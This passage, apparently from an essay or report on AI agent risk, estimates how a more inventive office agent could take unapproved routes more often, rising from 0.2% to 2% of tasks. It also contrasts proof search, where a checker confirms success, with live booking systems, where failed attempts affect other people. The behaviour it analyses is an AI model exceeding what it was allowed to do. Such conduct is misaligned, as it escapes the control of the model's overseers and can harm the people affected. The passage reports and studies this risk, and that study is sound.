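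A more inventive agent could still show more unwanted behaviour in other settings. Suppose an office agent finds an unapproved route in 2% of its tasks and uses one in ten of those it finds, so that it takes an unapproved route in 0.2% of tasks. If a more inventive successor finds one in 20% of tasks and is just as willing to use it, the rate rises to 2%.

It is uncertain how much of the ability shown in mathematics would carry over to such work. The airline case also involved combining two known operations, but on a tiny scale and with the rules written out for the model. A model searching for a proof can try and discard hundreds of ideas using only computing time, and a checker can confirm when it has succeeded. An agent working with a live booking system often has no such checker, and some of its failed attempts will affect other people.
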